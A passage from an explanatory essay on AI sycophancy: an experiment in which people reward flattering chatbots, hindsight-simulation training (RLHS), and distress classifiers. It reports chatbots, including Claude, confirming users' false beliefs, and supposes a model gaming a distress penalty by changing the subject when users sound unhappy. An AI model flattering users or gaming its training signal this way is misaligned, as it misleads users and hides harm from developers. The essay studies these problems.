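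We don't know whether it hurt her, because nobody asked her. Participants said what they intended to do, and the researchers didn't check whether they later apologised. In the experiment with real quarrels, some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also chose how each chatbot behaved, so the experiment shows that people reward sycophancy, but not that people's ratings had caused it in the models the researchers tested.

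### Asking again later, and looking for distress

One partial remedy is to show people the simulated consequences of an answer before they rate it. *RLHS* (2025), by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, calls this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. For example, if a shopping assistant falsely says that a camera is waterproof, a customer who rates the answer immediately may be delighted. With hindsight simulation, the rater first sees what could happen next, such as the camera failing in a swimming pool. In simulations of three advisory tasks and in experiments with people, this training served users better than training on immediate feedback, and users remained highly satisfied.

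Simulated hindsight should help most with harms that users would eventually notice. It may also help with some they would never notice, because the simulation can show the rater what really happened. Asking users again a month later wouldn't show them that. Most people who acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed still believed them, so they might well have given Claude another thumbs-up.

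But somebody has to decide what the simulation includes. If it follows only the user, it still leaves out any harm to his sister. Even if it includes her, the rater has to care about her for that harm to affect the rating. The simulation also can't reveal harms that its makers don't know about. A 1968 simulation of a driver buying leaded petrol would have shown a pleasant journey but not the harm from the lead. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture long and complicated chains of cause and effect.

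Developers can also look for distress directly. Using classifiers, Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as suicidal thoughts or several crises at once, in about one in 300 conversations. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that take longer to reason. This could help a user who writes that he wants to die, but it would do less for one who hides his distress or is happily planning to give his savings to a prophet.

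How developers use a distress detector matters as much as how well it works. If they use it only to decide when a chatbot should offer a helpline or a more careful answer, the model is not rewarded for keeping the readings low. If developers penalized the model for high readings during training, it could improve its score by helping distressed users, but also by changing the subject whenever someone began to sound unhappy.
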